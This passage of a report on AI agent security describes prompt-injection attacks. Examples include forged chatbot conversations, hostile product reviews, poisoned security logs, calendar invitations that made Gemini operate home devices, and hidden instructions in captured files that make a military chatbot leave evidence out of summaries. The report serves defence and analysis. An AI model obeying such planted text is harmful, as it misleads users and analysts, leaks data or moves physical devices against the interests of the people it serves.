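A separate account is dangerous only if its permissions are broad. An account that can read only the staff handbook is safer than any employee's account. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without properly limited permissions can read or change sensitive data that its owner did not intend it to access. The agent may do this across several systems in one task, without anyone approving each step.

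### Default accounts in Google's Vertex AI

Cloud customers often use the account their provider supplies. *Double Agents*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines this account in Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running agents. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that revealed the credentials of the account it ran under. Google managed this account and set its default permissions.

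With these credentials, the researchers could read every file in the customer project's cloud storage, whatever the agent's job was. They could also download restricted software that Google uses to run the service. In principle, the credentials also covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but by default the account lacked a second permission needed to open them.

The researchers wrote the malicious agent themselves, so they showed what a compromised agent could reach but not that an injection could compromise one. But an insider may not need an injection. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026) reported that default settings in two parts of Vertex AI let users with few privileges take on the greater authority of Google's service accounts.

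After Unit 42's report, Google explained the accounts more fully in its documentation. It also changed how developers deploy agents, so the demonstration may no longer work as published. Google confirmed that other controls stop the account from altering the software that all customers' agents run on. It advises customers to replace the default account with their own, limited to the permissions the agent needs, but this works only for customers who know to do it.

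### How connectors add up

Each connector may add one or more parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta". A chatbot with three sources that outsiders can write to, four private data stores and two outward channels has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible routes for data theft. Connecting a shared mailbox adds one of each, which raises the number to 4 × 5 × 3 = 60. Not every route will work, but whoever approves the mailbox has 36 more to consider, most of which involve systems that were already connected.

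Small businesses can now add such a chatbot to a website with a plugin, a ready-made program that links the site to a commercial model. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 of these plugins, which were on 10,417 websites in data from August 2024 and on 17,474 by April 2025. These totals overstate how many chatbots were in use, since the researchers checked 200 of the sites by hand and found a working chatbot on 125.

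### Forged conversations and customers' reviews

Eight chatbot plugins, used on about 8,000 sites, stored each conversation in the visitor's browser and passed it to the model without checking whether the visitor had changed it. A visitor could forge messages that appeared to come from the chatbot or, with seven of the eight plugins, from its developer. Training a model to prioritise some sources over others doesn't help if an attacker can label a message as the developer's. According to Kaya and colleagues, forgery made attacks three to eight times as effective at producing unintended behaviour, such as writing code for a visitor at the site owner's expense.

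The researchers also tested 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. They got the developer's instructions from 1% of the chatbots by simply asking, and from 73% by using forged messages. Most of these instructions were close copies of public templates, so the leak did little harm by itself.

The second main finding is that fifteen plugins could copy a site's pages into the chatbot's document store without separating the owner's text from text written by customers, which exposes the chatbots to indirect injection. The researchers picked 100 online shops at random from users of the most popular plugin and asked their chatbots about existing reviews. Thirteen gave details from the reviews, so a hostile review could have reached the model in the same way. The researchers planted nothing on the live sites. A hostile review would stay in the store and could affect many later customers.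 Most of the plugins didn't show site owners which text the chatbot had retrieved.

Seven plugins made this worse by giving retrieved text the same priority as the developer's instructions. In laboratory tests on 11 models, attacks worked least often when the software labelled retrieved text as a tool result, and up to five times as often when it didn't.

At first these chatbots could do little except answer questions. The most popular plugin added tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 chatbots using them. Of these, 42 had tools built by the site's own developer, for jobs such as tracking orders. In the laboratory, stricter instructions helped keep chatbots from doing unrelated work but didn't protect their tools. Under the least strict instructions, an ordinary visitor's message got the chatbot to misuse a notification tool in 2% of trials with OpenAI's models,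 33% with Anthropic's and 100% with Google's. These models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably resist such messages better.

The researchers reported the forgery flaw in October 2024. By December, the largest plugin had moved the conversation to its own server, which protected about half of the affected sites. The second largest still accepted forged messages and only logged a warning, because some customers' websites relied on changing messages. The researchers also told both companies about the risk from reviews, but neither had acted on it when the study was published.

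### Security logs that attackers help to write

A log is a record that software keeps of events such as logins and page requests. Security teams search logs for signs of an attack, and some now have a model read them first. Logs include text that outsiders send, such as the web address they request or the username they try. An attacker can therefore put text into the model's context without an account, just by probing a website.

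Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with artificial logs. Each test used 120 attack records and 80 harmless ones, with injections added to the attack records. The model had no tools and had to classify each record, summarise it or recommend a response. All the results come from GPT-4o mini, an old and small OpenAI model, so they don't show how often current models would fail.

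The table gives the share of injections that succeeded, averaged over four kinds of injection:

| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommendation | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain prompt | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Labels marking log text as untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Labels and a keyword filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Labels and a fixed set of answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

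The strongest defence more than halved the average success rate, but that average includes one kind of injection that never worked, and a real attacker would choose a more effective one. The most effective kind succeeded in 96% of summaries with the plain prompt and in 38% with the strongest defence. Limiting the model to a fixed set of answers keeps the attacker's words out of the output, but the model can still give the wrong answer.

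The model's most serious error is to mark a real attack "no action required". The analyst may then never open the record, even though the evidence is still in the log, and the intruder can continue. A false alarm is less serious because it just takes an analyst some time to check. Missing the attack gives the intruder no new permissions, only more time to use access obtained elsewhere.

Such errors can also be hard to detect automatically. In the summaries where 96% of injections succeeded, the model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but never explicitly labelled it as harmless. Pandey and Bhujang recommend letting a model advise inaction only when software can check the evidence, and having people review its advice on serious alerts.

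### A flaw in Google's cloud assistant

The security company Tenable had already found a similar weakness in a real product. Its *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) concerns Google's assistant for cloud customers, which can explain their logs. The researchers sent a request containing an injection to a test customer's public service, without logging in, and the service logged it. When the customer asked about the log entry, the assistant followed the injected text and showed a phishing link in its answer. The customer could see the injected text only by opening further details.

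The assistant failed to keep log data separate from instructions, and the attack reached the customer's screen. *The Trifecta*, Tenable's longer account, notes that the assistant also had permission to list the customer's cloud resources. An attacker might also have made it search for badly set permissions and put the results in a link. Tenable described this as possible but demonstrated only the phishing link, and rated the flaw's severity as medium.

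Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed it. The assistant no longer shows clickable links in its log summaries. This removes the easiest way to send a customer to a phishing site, but hostile text can still reach the model and lead it to report wrongly that there are no problems.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps customers keep their cloud systems running, has had flaws of a more ordinary kind. According to Microsoft, it can manage storage, networks and databases, and customers can set it up to automate anything that Azure's command-line tool can do. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-32173* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's record of a flaw published in April, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. The agent's gateway didn't properly check who was connecting, so an outsider could obtain information. STAR Labs' *Azure SRE Agent* (2026)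 lists the flaw as fixed and not exploited. The second flaw, recorded in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), scored 9.9. The agent lacked an authorisation check, so someone with an ordinary account could gain greater privileges. Microsoft had an official fix for this flaw too. Neither record mentions prompt injection, and a model that resisted every injection would not have fixed either flaw.

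### What private hosting protects

A business that distrusts large shared services can use a private platform instead. *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs on inexpensive computers in several places, joined by an encrypted network. Small businesses share these computers, but the platform runs their chatbots in separate containers and limits each business to its own data.

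This separation can greatly reduce what an attacker gains. If 50 shops each keep 2,000 customer records on a platform, an account limited to one shop exposes 2,000 records, compared with 100,000 for an account that can read everything. But a hijacked chatbot may still reach all 2,000, because one shop's customers aren't separated from each other. Encrypting the network doesn't prevent this either, because encryption protects all messages in transit, including the attacker's.

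The researchers used a chatbot for an Australian seller of table sports equipment to test the platform's defences against injection. They tested three models with 250 ordinary questions and 250 injections. Without added defences, the models caught only one to three of the 250 injections. This counts the attacks that a model recognised and refused, so it doesn't show how many attacks would have exposed data.

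A separate detector caught 81.6% of the injections and wrongly flagged one ordinary question. When given special instructions, the model caught between 99.6% and 100%. The researchers had repeatedly refined these instructions against known kinds of attack, and warn that the results may not carry over to new attacks or other businesses. They didn't try to break the separation between tenants, so the benefits of private hosting are inferred from the platform's design rather than tested.

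Hosting the platform privately also doesn't guarantee that conversations stay private. In the tests, the platform reached all three models through online interfaces, and one was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which runs on an outside company's computers. A business that wants to keep its customers' messages in-house has to host the model as well.

The platform has one protection that works even if an injection succeeds. It removes obvious personal details from a shop's documents before adding them to the chatbot's store, so the chatbot can't reveal those details. The filter will miss some less obvious ones.

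### Who has to secure what

Cloud providers accept different amounts of responsibility depending on what they sell. Microsoft takes operational responsibility for all of a finished product such as Copilot, including its plugins. Customers who build their own application on Azure share responsibility for the model's design and integration. Microsoft therefore advises companies to start with finished products, which leave them less to secure. However, these customers depend on the provider for fixes, as Copilot's users did with EchoLeak.

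Amazon's cloud division, AWS, puts more of the responsibility on developers. *Prompt injection security*, its guidance for the model service Bedrock, says that preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". It compares this to a managed database, where Amazon secures the database and the customer prevents SQL injection. The customer does write the application in both cases, but Bedrock's customers have no equivalent of the parameterised query. Amazon advises them to add filters, test the application and limit its permissions, but only the permission limits still work if the model follows an injected instruction.

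CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry coalition, divides the work among more parties. One of its examples is an injection that makes a customer chatbot expose personal data from a database:

| Party | What it answers for |
|---|---|
| Model provider | How easily the model follows injections, and a published account of its known weaknesses |
| Cloud provider | Keeping tenants apart, so that the damage doesn't spread |
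| Application developer | Checks on input, and access controls that keep the chatbot away from personal data |
| Organisation using the chatbot | Deciding which data is sensitive and what the chatbot may read, and responding to incidents |

This division separates the company that builds a chatbot from the one that uses it, which is more useful than placing all the responsibility on "the customer". For example, a shop owner could decide not to connect customer records to a website plugin, but only the plugin's maker could stop it from accepting forged conversations.

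The framework gives the shop owner no way to make the plugin's maker act. CoSAI leaves penalties and compensation to the law and to contracts between the parties. Kaya and colleagues reported the forged-conversation flaw to eight plugin makers. Four replied within three days, and only the largest of the eight is known to have fixed it.

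## IoT: when a chatbot can operate physical devices

The *Internet of Things* (IoT) refers to everyday objects that connect to a network, such as locks, lamps, boilers and cameras. *Operational technology* (OT) is the equipment and software that run physical processes, for example in a power station or a water treatment plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, follows NIST in defining OT broadly to include any programmable system that interacts with the physical environment, even a building's fire controls.

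### From a sentence to a device command

Suppose a resident tells the assistant in her bedroom that the room is too bright. Software transcribes her words and adds a description of the home to the model's context. In an example from *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026), the description lists each room's devices, their current settings, the range of each setting and the methods the model may use. The bedroom light is on, at a brightness of 65 out of 100. The developer has told the model to reply only with machine instructions, or with an error if the device doesn't exist.

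The model might produce a tool call that sets the brightness to 30. Other software sends the command to the lamp, which dims. The lamp carries out any valid command from an account authorised to control it, so a hijacked assistant can be a confused deputy for physical devices too.

A wrong command doesn't prove that anyone attacked the assistant. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) uses HomeBench, a set of 175,000 smart-home test cases. In earlier tests that the paper cites, the best model scored 38% on the hardest category, which mixes possible and impossible requests for several devices.

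### What differs from an office assistant

Some physical effects can't be reversed, unlike the deletion of a file that a company has backed up. If a chatbot unlocks a door and a burglar gets in, locking it again doesn't undo the burglary. Other effects are trivial, such as a light that comes on at noon. The harm depends on the device and when it is operated, and the command may not show either.

Devices also often stay in use after their makers stop issuing updates. The assistant is easier to change. Diaz (2026), in *Gemini acting funny?*, reported in October that Google was releasing a major update for Gemini for Home, its struggling household assistant. An update like this can stop the assistant from sending a bad command, but it can't add a safety check to an old lock that accepts every command from the owner's account.

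An email assistant normally serves one logged-in person, but a smart speaker in the kitchen may serve parents, children, a lodger and guests, all through the owner's account. If the speaker doesn't check who is talking, anyone within range of its microphone can act with the owner's permissions.

Smart speakers and games consoles had this weakness long before they used large language models. In 2014, an actor in a Microsoft television advertisement gave a voice command to an Xbox, and consoles in viewers' homes responded. In January 2017, a news presenter repeated the words of a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Amazon's Alexa, and the broadcast triggered orders from viewers' devices.

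Neither broadcaster meant to attack anyone. The devices recognised the words correctly but failed to authenticate the speaker. A spoken PIN or voice recognition can help with that, but not with text planted in an email or calendar. An attacker who plants text also doesn't need a loudspeaker within range of the home.

### Telling a command from background talk

Newer assistants can process video and sound directly, so there is more input they could mistake for a command. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) staged and filmed 17 scenes containing television speech, text on screens, overheard conversations and genuine requests. The correct response was to act in three scenes and do nothing in the other 14.

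| System | Acted when it shouldn't have (of 14) | Acted when it should have (of 3) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 |
| Model with video | 0 | 0 |
| Model with video and a transcript of the speech | 4 | 0 |
| Two models, with a third deciding between them | 1 | 1 |

The simple detectors, which respond to a wake word, a body position or a phrase on a screen, reacted to everything. The models ignored nearly every genuine request. Only three of the 17 scenes called for action. In one of them a person had really fallen, and every model setup failed to raise the alarm. A system that never did anything would have been right in the other 14 scenes, an accuracy of 82%, so a single accuracy score is a poor measure of safety in a home.

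This pilot study used so few scenes that one more or less would noticeably change the percentages. The researchers worked out what simple detectors would do instead of running them, and the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Still, they sensibly propose using a motion sensor to detect possible falls and the model to rule out false alarms, such as a yoga pose.

### "Invitation Is All You Need"

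*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 indirect injection attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, delivered through invitations, emails and shared documents. In three of these attacks, text in a calendar invitation led Gemini to operate devices in a home. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the lights going out in a Tel Aviv flat and its window shutters rolling up. The researchers also switched on the boiler. In other attacks, they started a video call that showed the user, found the user's approximate location and extracted the subject of an email.

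The attacker needed the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. Gemini's calendar tool couldn't control the home, and Google had separated the tools so that only a central model could start them. But that model received the calendar tool's output, including the attacker's text, and had permission to operate the devices.

Nassi and colleagues rated the risks with a method adapted from a car security standard. They scored the harm to safety, privacy, money and daily life, and used the worst of the four scores as the attack's impact. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3 for factors such as the skill, equipment and preparation an attacker would need. They then used a grid to combine impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

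| Attack | Impact | Risk without safeguards | Expected risk with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | Moderate | High | Low |
| Switching the lights | Moderate | High | Low |

The researchers gave the windows the top rating because someone could violate the resident's privacy by photographing them at home. They rated the danger of a burglar climbing in as "severe", one step lower, which would have given a risk of "very high". They rated ten of the 14 attacks as high or worse, which is 71%, although the paper gives 73%.

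The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone carries it out. The researchers could therefore call most of the attacks "very likely" while Google called such attacks "exceedingly rare", as Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* reports. The researchers tested only their own accounts and devices, so the study involved no real victims.

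The lower ratings in the last column are a forecast. The researchers assumed that Google would adopt the five safeguards they recommend, and that an attacker would then need expert skill, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge and months of preparation. Under these assumptions, the six likelihood scores become 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2. Their average is 1.17, slightly below the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If one score were a point higher, for instance because an attacker needed weeks instead of months, the average would be 1.33. The likelihood would then rise to "moderately likely", and the risk for the windows would go from medium back to high.

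### Google's repairs and later findings

The researchers reported the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. In a statement to the researchers on 26 June, Google said it had added more confirmation requests before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injections. Google called the techniques "theoretical", though the researchers had given it videos of the attacks working.

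In January 2026, the security company Miggo showed that, despite these repairs, attackers could again use calendar invitations to mislead Gemini, this time to steal data. According to Android Authority, Google then added new protections.

SafeBreach, Yair's employer, discovered another attack that directly concerned home devices and worked through phone notifications, as Fadilpašić reported in June in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (2026). The attack could make Gemini treat a user's reply as consent to something the user hadn't knowingly approved. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026), SafeBreach told Google about the attack in August 2025, and Google reduced the risk in mid-November by improving its detection.

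That weakens the case for relying on confirmations, one of Google's main fixes in 2025. A confirmation protects the user only if she can see exactly what will happen and ordinary software ties her answer to that one action. SafeBreach reported the new route about two months after Google's statement. Its researchers are specialists, so this doesn't refute the forecast that an attack would take expert skill, but it suggests that preparation may not take months.

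### Choosing from a fixed list

A developer can limit the damage by letting the model choose only from a list of actions and having ordinary software check the choice. Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, proposed such a design in May for IoT gateways, the small computers that connect a group of devices to a wider network. Their system chooses how a gateway should respond to a network attack:

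1. Ordinary software summarises the traffic, the type of attack and the gateway's spare capacity.
2. Language models propose responses from a catalogue of ten, such as blocking a sender or isolating part of the network.
3. Ordinary software selects the best combination whose responses don't conflict or overload the gateway.
4. A model writes a plan for carrying out the selection, and ordinary software checks the plan, including the order of its steps.
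5. If the plan fails the check, the gateway uses a simple default, such as limiting traffic.

If *P* is the catalogue and *Y* the set of responses the gateway carries out from an approved plan, the check guarantees that

*Y* ⊆ *P*

whatever the models write. An injection can't add an eleventh response. It might still get the models to propose a poor choice from the ten, such as blocking a harmless device.

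The researchers replayed recorded attack traffic on ten Raspberry Pi computers. The check rejected 496 of 500 plans in one run and 995 of 1,000 in another, so the gateways used the default more than 99% of the time. Jamshidi and colleagues present this as strict enforcement, but the reasons they list account for only 22 of the 496 rejections and 40 of the 995. The system is safe in the same limited way as the home assistant that ignored every request, because it rejects nearly every plan.

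A typical decision took about 22 seconds, nearly all of it spent on five stages of model calls. This is far too slow for a light switch, though a simpler system could run the same kind of check with one model call. The experiment didn't include injections aimed at the models, so the guarantee rests on the design. It holds only if an attacker can't change the catalogue or the checking software.

None of the ten responses operates a lock or a boiler, but home systems can use the same principle. Home Assistant, a popular free program for running smart homes, has an interface that lets a model request only predefined types of action on devices the owner has made available. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez decided against it because it excluded all administrative tasks. They used a broader interface to give their agents more autonomy, and tested the agents in a controlled setting with both real and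 simulated devices. Other developers will face the same choice, because every action they add makes an agent more useful to its owner and to an attacker.

### An allowed command at the wrong time

Suppose a family adds "unlock the front door" to its assistant's list of allowed commands because they often have their hands full. An injected command to unlock the door at three in the morning passes the check because the command is on the list, the lock exists and the account may operate it.

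*Sapien* (2026), which proposes a system for controlling agents, identifies the general fault that a fixed list of allowed actions permits too much because it can't take changing circumstances into account. A simple check allows an action *a* whenever it is on the list *L*, or *a* ∈ *L*. A better check allows it only when *a* ∈ *L*(*s*), where *L*(*s*) is the list for the home's current state *s*.

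Smart homes already record some of this information. The simulated home in *From Ideal to Real* (2026) has three modes, "home", "away" and "sleep", and one of its safety rules requires the temperature to stay within a set range when people are at home or asleep. The family could likewise allow unlocking only in "home" mode, or require a resident to confirm it on her own phone:

| Situation | Fixed list | Only in "home" mode | Only if a resident confirms |
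|---|---|---|---|
| Resident indoors lets in a friend | Unlocks | Unlocks | Unlocks |
| Planted text, everyone out | Unlocks | Stays locked | Stays locked, unless someone confirms by mistake |
| Planted text, family watching television | Unlocks | Unlocks | Stays locked, unless someone confirms by mistake |
| Resident comes back to an empty house | Unlocks | Stays locked | Unlocks |

The "home" rule stops a burglar while the family is away, but it also shuts out a resident who has just come back, and it gives no protection when the family is in. Asking for confirmation works better in all four situations, as long as people read what they are confirming.

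A rule based on the state of the home also fails if the assistant can change that state. An injection could switch the mode from "away" to "home" and then unlock the door, using two permitted commands. The family would have to remove the mode setting from the assistant's permitted commands, or have the software check occupancy with sensors the assistant can't adjust.

A locked door can be dangerous too, for instance in a fire, so people inside must always be able to open it by hand. The family could also remove unlocking from the list. They would lose a small convenience, but no text in a calendar could then make the assistant open the door.

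### Guidance for industrial plants

On 3 December 2025, CISA and agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published guidance on AI in critical infrastructure. They ask operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, assign responsibility for it, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

It places AI systems on a common six-level model of an industrial site. Level 0 holds the sensors and motors, level 1 holds the controllers that run them, and levels 4 and 5 hold the company's business networks. Predictive models, such as those that detect a failing pump from its vibration, typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

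The agencies list prompt injection among the risks, but their firmest advice about language models is that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they may be unreliable and produce plausible falsehoods. This advice would apply even to a model that resisted every injection.

The agencies recommend that the plant push data out to the AI system, and that the AI system have no permanent connection into the plant's network. A hijacked chatbot on the business network then can't send a command to a controller, but it can still give bad advice. In one of the agencies' examples, a system with read-only access to plant data recommends when to take equipment out of service for maintenance. If an attacker could influence a system like that, an engineer might shut down a healthy generator or leave a failing one running.

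The agencies therefore want people involved in critical decisions and advise against letting AI actively control equipment without them. They recognise that human oversight has limits, because a fault can grow before operators notice it, false alarms tire them, and staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. They recommend that every AI-assisted process be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend that operators record the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from the actions of a person or another machine. The agencies state that all of these measures are voluntary.

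The agencies base this guidance on engineering judgement and the known weaknesses of the models, and they describe no case in which an injected chatbot moved industrial equipment. In the research on homes, by contrast, Nassi and colleagues made a widely used product move real shutters. Success rates from homes don't carry over to plants, because the Tel Aviv flat had a single assistant with direct control of its devices, while a plant that follows the guidance has separate networks, controllers and staff between the assistant and the equipment. A plant that gave an agent direct access to its controllers would lose much of that separation, and its equipment could do far more damage than a boiler.

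## Defence: chatbots on military networks

Armed forces separate their networks too. The US Defense Department has separate networks for unclassified, secret and top-secret data. This gives a hijacked chatbot fewer ways to send data to an outsider than it would have in an ordinary company. But the Department's main chatbot platform runs on the unclassified network, which has internet access, and even the closed networks take in text that outsiders wrote.

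### GenAI.mil

The Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. Its AI office, CDAO, promised more models for all military staff, civilian employees and contractors in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Many first heard of the platform from a pop-up on their screens. A senior Army official said colleagues wondered whether someone had hacked their computers, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025).

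On 31 August 2026, the Department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government to its enterprise generative AI portal. It had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but the two sides fell out over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

Staff use the platform mostly for paperwork, such as policy, logistics and planning documents. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reports that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Pentagon and OpenAI officials said they didn't want to use the platform's models for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its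 own ChatGPT today* (2026).

Official figures for the use of GenAI.mil conflict. In June, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September, another senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Michael's figure was therefore probably the number of people who had tried it. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week as Mazol's remarks, reported a weekly figure higher than his total.

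The starting figure of 80,000 is also doubtful. An earlier Air Force chatbot, NIPRGPT, had 700,000 users before GenAI.mil replaced it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

Rare failures would add up under any of these figures. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports more than 57 million prompts by May. If one prompt in a million had led a model to follow hostile text, there would have been about 57 cases by then.

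Users can also build their own assistants. ChatGPT Mil offers custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that a user sets up for a particular job, and Grok has reusable "playbooks". Harper reports an official count of 100,000 agents from earlier in the year, while the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a release of 1 May, refers to hundreds of thousands. Some of these may be little more than saved instructions. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling in travel forms. What an attacker could gain depends on what the agents can read or do, which the May release doesn't list.

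### What an Impact Level covers

An *Impact Level* is the Defense Department's grade for how sensitive the data in a cloud service may be. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) from DISA, the agency that runs the Department's networks, bases the levels on that sensitivity and on the harm a security failure would cause.

| Level | Data the service may hold | Main connection for military users |
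|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-risk unclassified data | Internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet, the unclassified military network |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security data | NIPRNet |
| 6 | Classified data up to Secret | SIPRNet, the secret network |

Controlled unclassified information isn't secret, but a law or government policy requires or permits agencies to restrict its handling. All three products on GenAI.mil have Level 5 authorisation. The Navy nevertheless forbids its staff to enter personal or health information, according to Military Times.

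"Impact Level 7" does not appear in DISA's guide, whose levels go no higher than Secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

A commercial service needs two approvals. For the first, an outside assessor checks the service against the government's standard cloud controls and the military's additional ones, which cover areas such as separating data, vetting the provider's staff and monitoring the service. DISA then decides whether to grant a provisional authorisation, which it defines as "an acknowledgement of risk". For the second, an official responsible for the particular mission looks at how the service will be used and decides whether to accept the risk to that mission's data, so a service that DISA has authorised can still be unsuitable for a given mission.

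The impact level indicates what data a service may hold and doesn't measure how often the model follows injected instructions. *IL5/6 won't save you*, by the security vendor F5, argues that secure hosting doesn't stop injection. F5 has a commercial interest in this view, but moving a model to a secure facility doesn't change how it responds to instructions in a document.

The products on GenAI.mil have had other tests. A former defence official told Nextgov that while DISA builds the environment for a model, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February 2026, and an OpenAI official had expected it to be ready in early July, almost two months before it launched. The NSA may have tried injections during that time, but Nextgov's sources gave no results.

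### The move to classified networks

On 1 May 2026, the Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy their AI at Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense and *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Obis, 2026) both noted that the Department gave no date for the models' availability. In September, Mazol still described the secret and top-secret networks as a future step.

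Breaking Defense reports that the military was already using Claude on classified networks as part of Maven, a set of tools from the software company Palantir. DefenseScoop also mentions a chatbot called SIPRGPT among the Department's earlier systems.

DISA requires a Level 6 service to run on dedicated infrastructure, but expects that infrastructure to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial offering. This makes sense for cost and maintenance, but a foreign intelligence service could study the commercial version for weaknesses that the military version may share.

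### How hostile text reaches a closed system

Gemini for Government was connected to outside text from the start. CDAO announced that the model would draw on web pages through Google Search to make its answers more reliable. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the product seemed to use a stored collection of web content by default. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy" in any context and doubted that an average user would know to look for the setting that turns it off. Google did not answer DefenseScoop's detailed questions.

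The official was worried about unreliable sources, but a web page can also contain instructions. If the official was right that the chatbot reads a stored copy, it doesn't have to contact the website, which removes one way for data to leave the network. The copy would still include any instructions that someone had put on the page before Google copied it.

Users also bring in documents. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists reviewing procurement and contracting materials among the intended uses. A company bidding for a contract could hide an instruction in its proposal, as the job applicant did in a CV. The Department's own documents are safer. CDAO is moving data into GenAI.mil from GAMECHANGER, a search tool with more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and an outsider would have difficulty planting text in those documents.

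An enemy's words can reach a classified network without a web search, because collecting them is part of the network's purpose. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, distinguishes finished intelligence from raw reporting. Raw reporting can include intercepted messages and captured files. Suppose an analyst copies the contents of a captured laptop to a secret network and asks a chatbot to summarise them. If the laptop's owner expected to lose it, they could have left an injection on it without ever having access to the network.

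Such an attacker may not know which model will read the text, what the analyst will ask or whether the attack worked, so they can't refine it from one attempt to the next, as the automated attacker in Anthropic's stress tests could. Practising on a commercial version of the model would help with some of this.

### Is an injection harmless on an isolated network?

People who trust network isolation mainly expect it to prevent theft, and they have a good argument. An injection hidden in files from a captured laptop could make the chatbot search for secret plans, but the laptop's owner would never receive them because the network has no outside connection.

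That argument doesn't apply fully to GenAI.mil. According to DISA, NIPRNet is also the main route to the internet for many military organisations. OpenAI states that the platform's data stays in the government environment and that it does not train its public or commercial models on this data. This protects against one kind of leak, but the chatbot's answers still appear on computers that can reach the internet. A link or image in an answer could carry data out, depending on settings that the Department hasn't described in its announcements.

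Isolation also doesn't protect people on the same network from one another. If a chatbot on a secret network runs its searches through a shared account with broad access, any user might use an injection to see a plan that only a few users are allowed to read. All of them are cleared for secret data, but most have no need to know the plan.

An attacker who wants to make a model's output inaccurate doesn't need a way to send data out. According to another passage from the Mack Institute, hidden directives in the data that a model reviews can make its output nonsensical or false, and the errors can be hard to detect. Suppose the analyst's laptop holds 300 messages, ten of which mention a bridge that the enemy is repairing. One message contains a hidden instruction to leave out the bridge. If the model follows it, the summary won't mention the bridge, and a commander may plan as if the enemy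 can't cross the river.

Military analysts compare sources to catch planted falsehoods. When a chatbot summarises 300 messages, the other 299 may contradict an ordinary false one, but an injected message can change how the chatbot treats all the others. Citations help an analyst check what the summary includes, but not what it omits. To find omissions, the analyst would have to read some of the original messages or use ordinary software to search them for words such as "bridge", and a team that adopted the chatbot to work faster may be reluctant to do either.

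An injection can also make a chatbot unavailable. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that attackers are already testing injections that change how a model works or prevent it from working. The attacker doesn't need to receive a reply, so even on a closed network, planted text might make an agent refuse a task or waste computing time on it, as happened with the database agent that stopped responding for 30 minutes.

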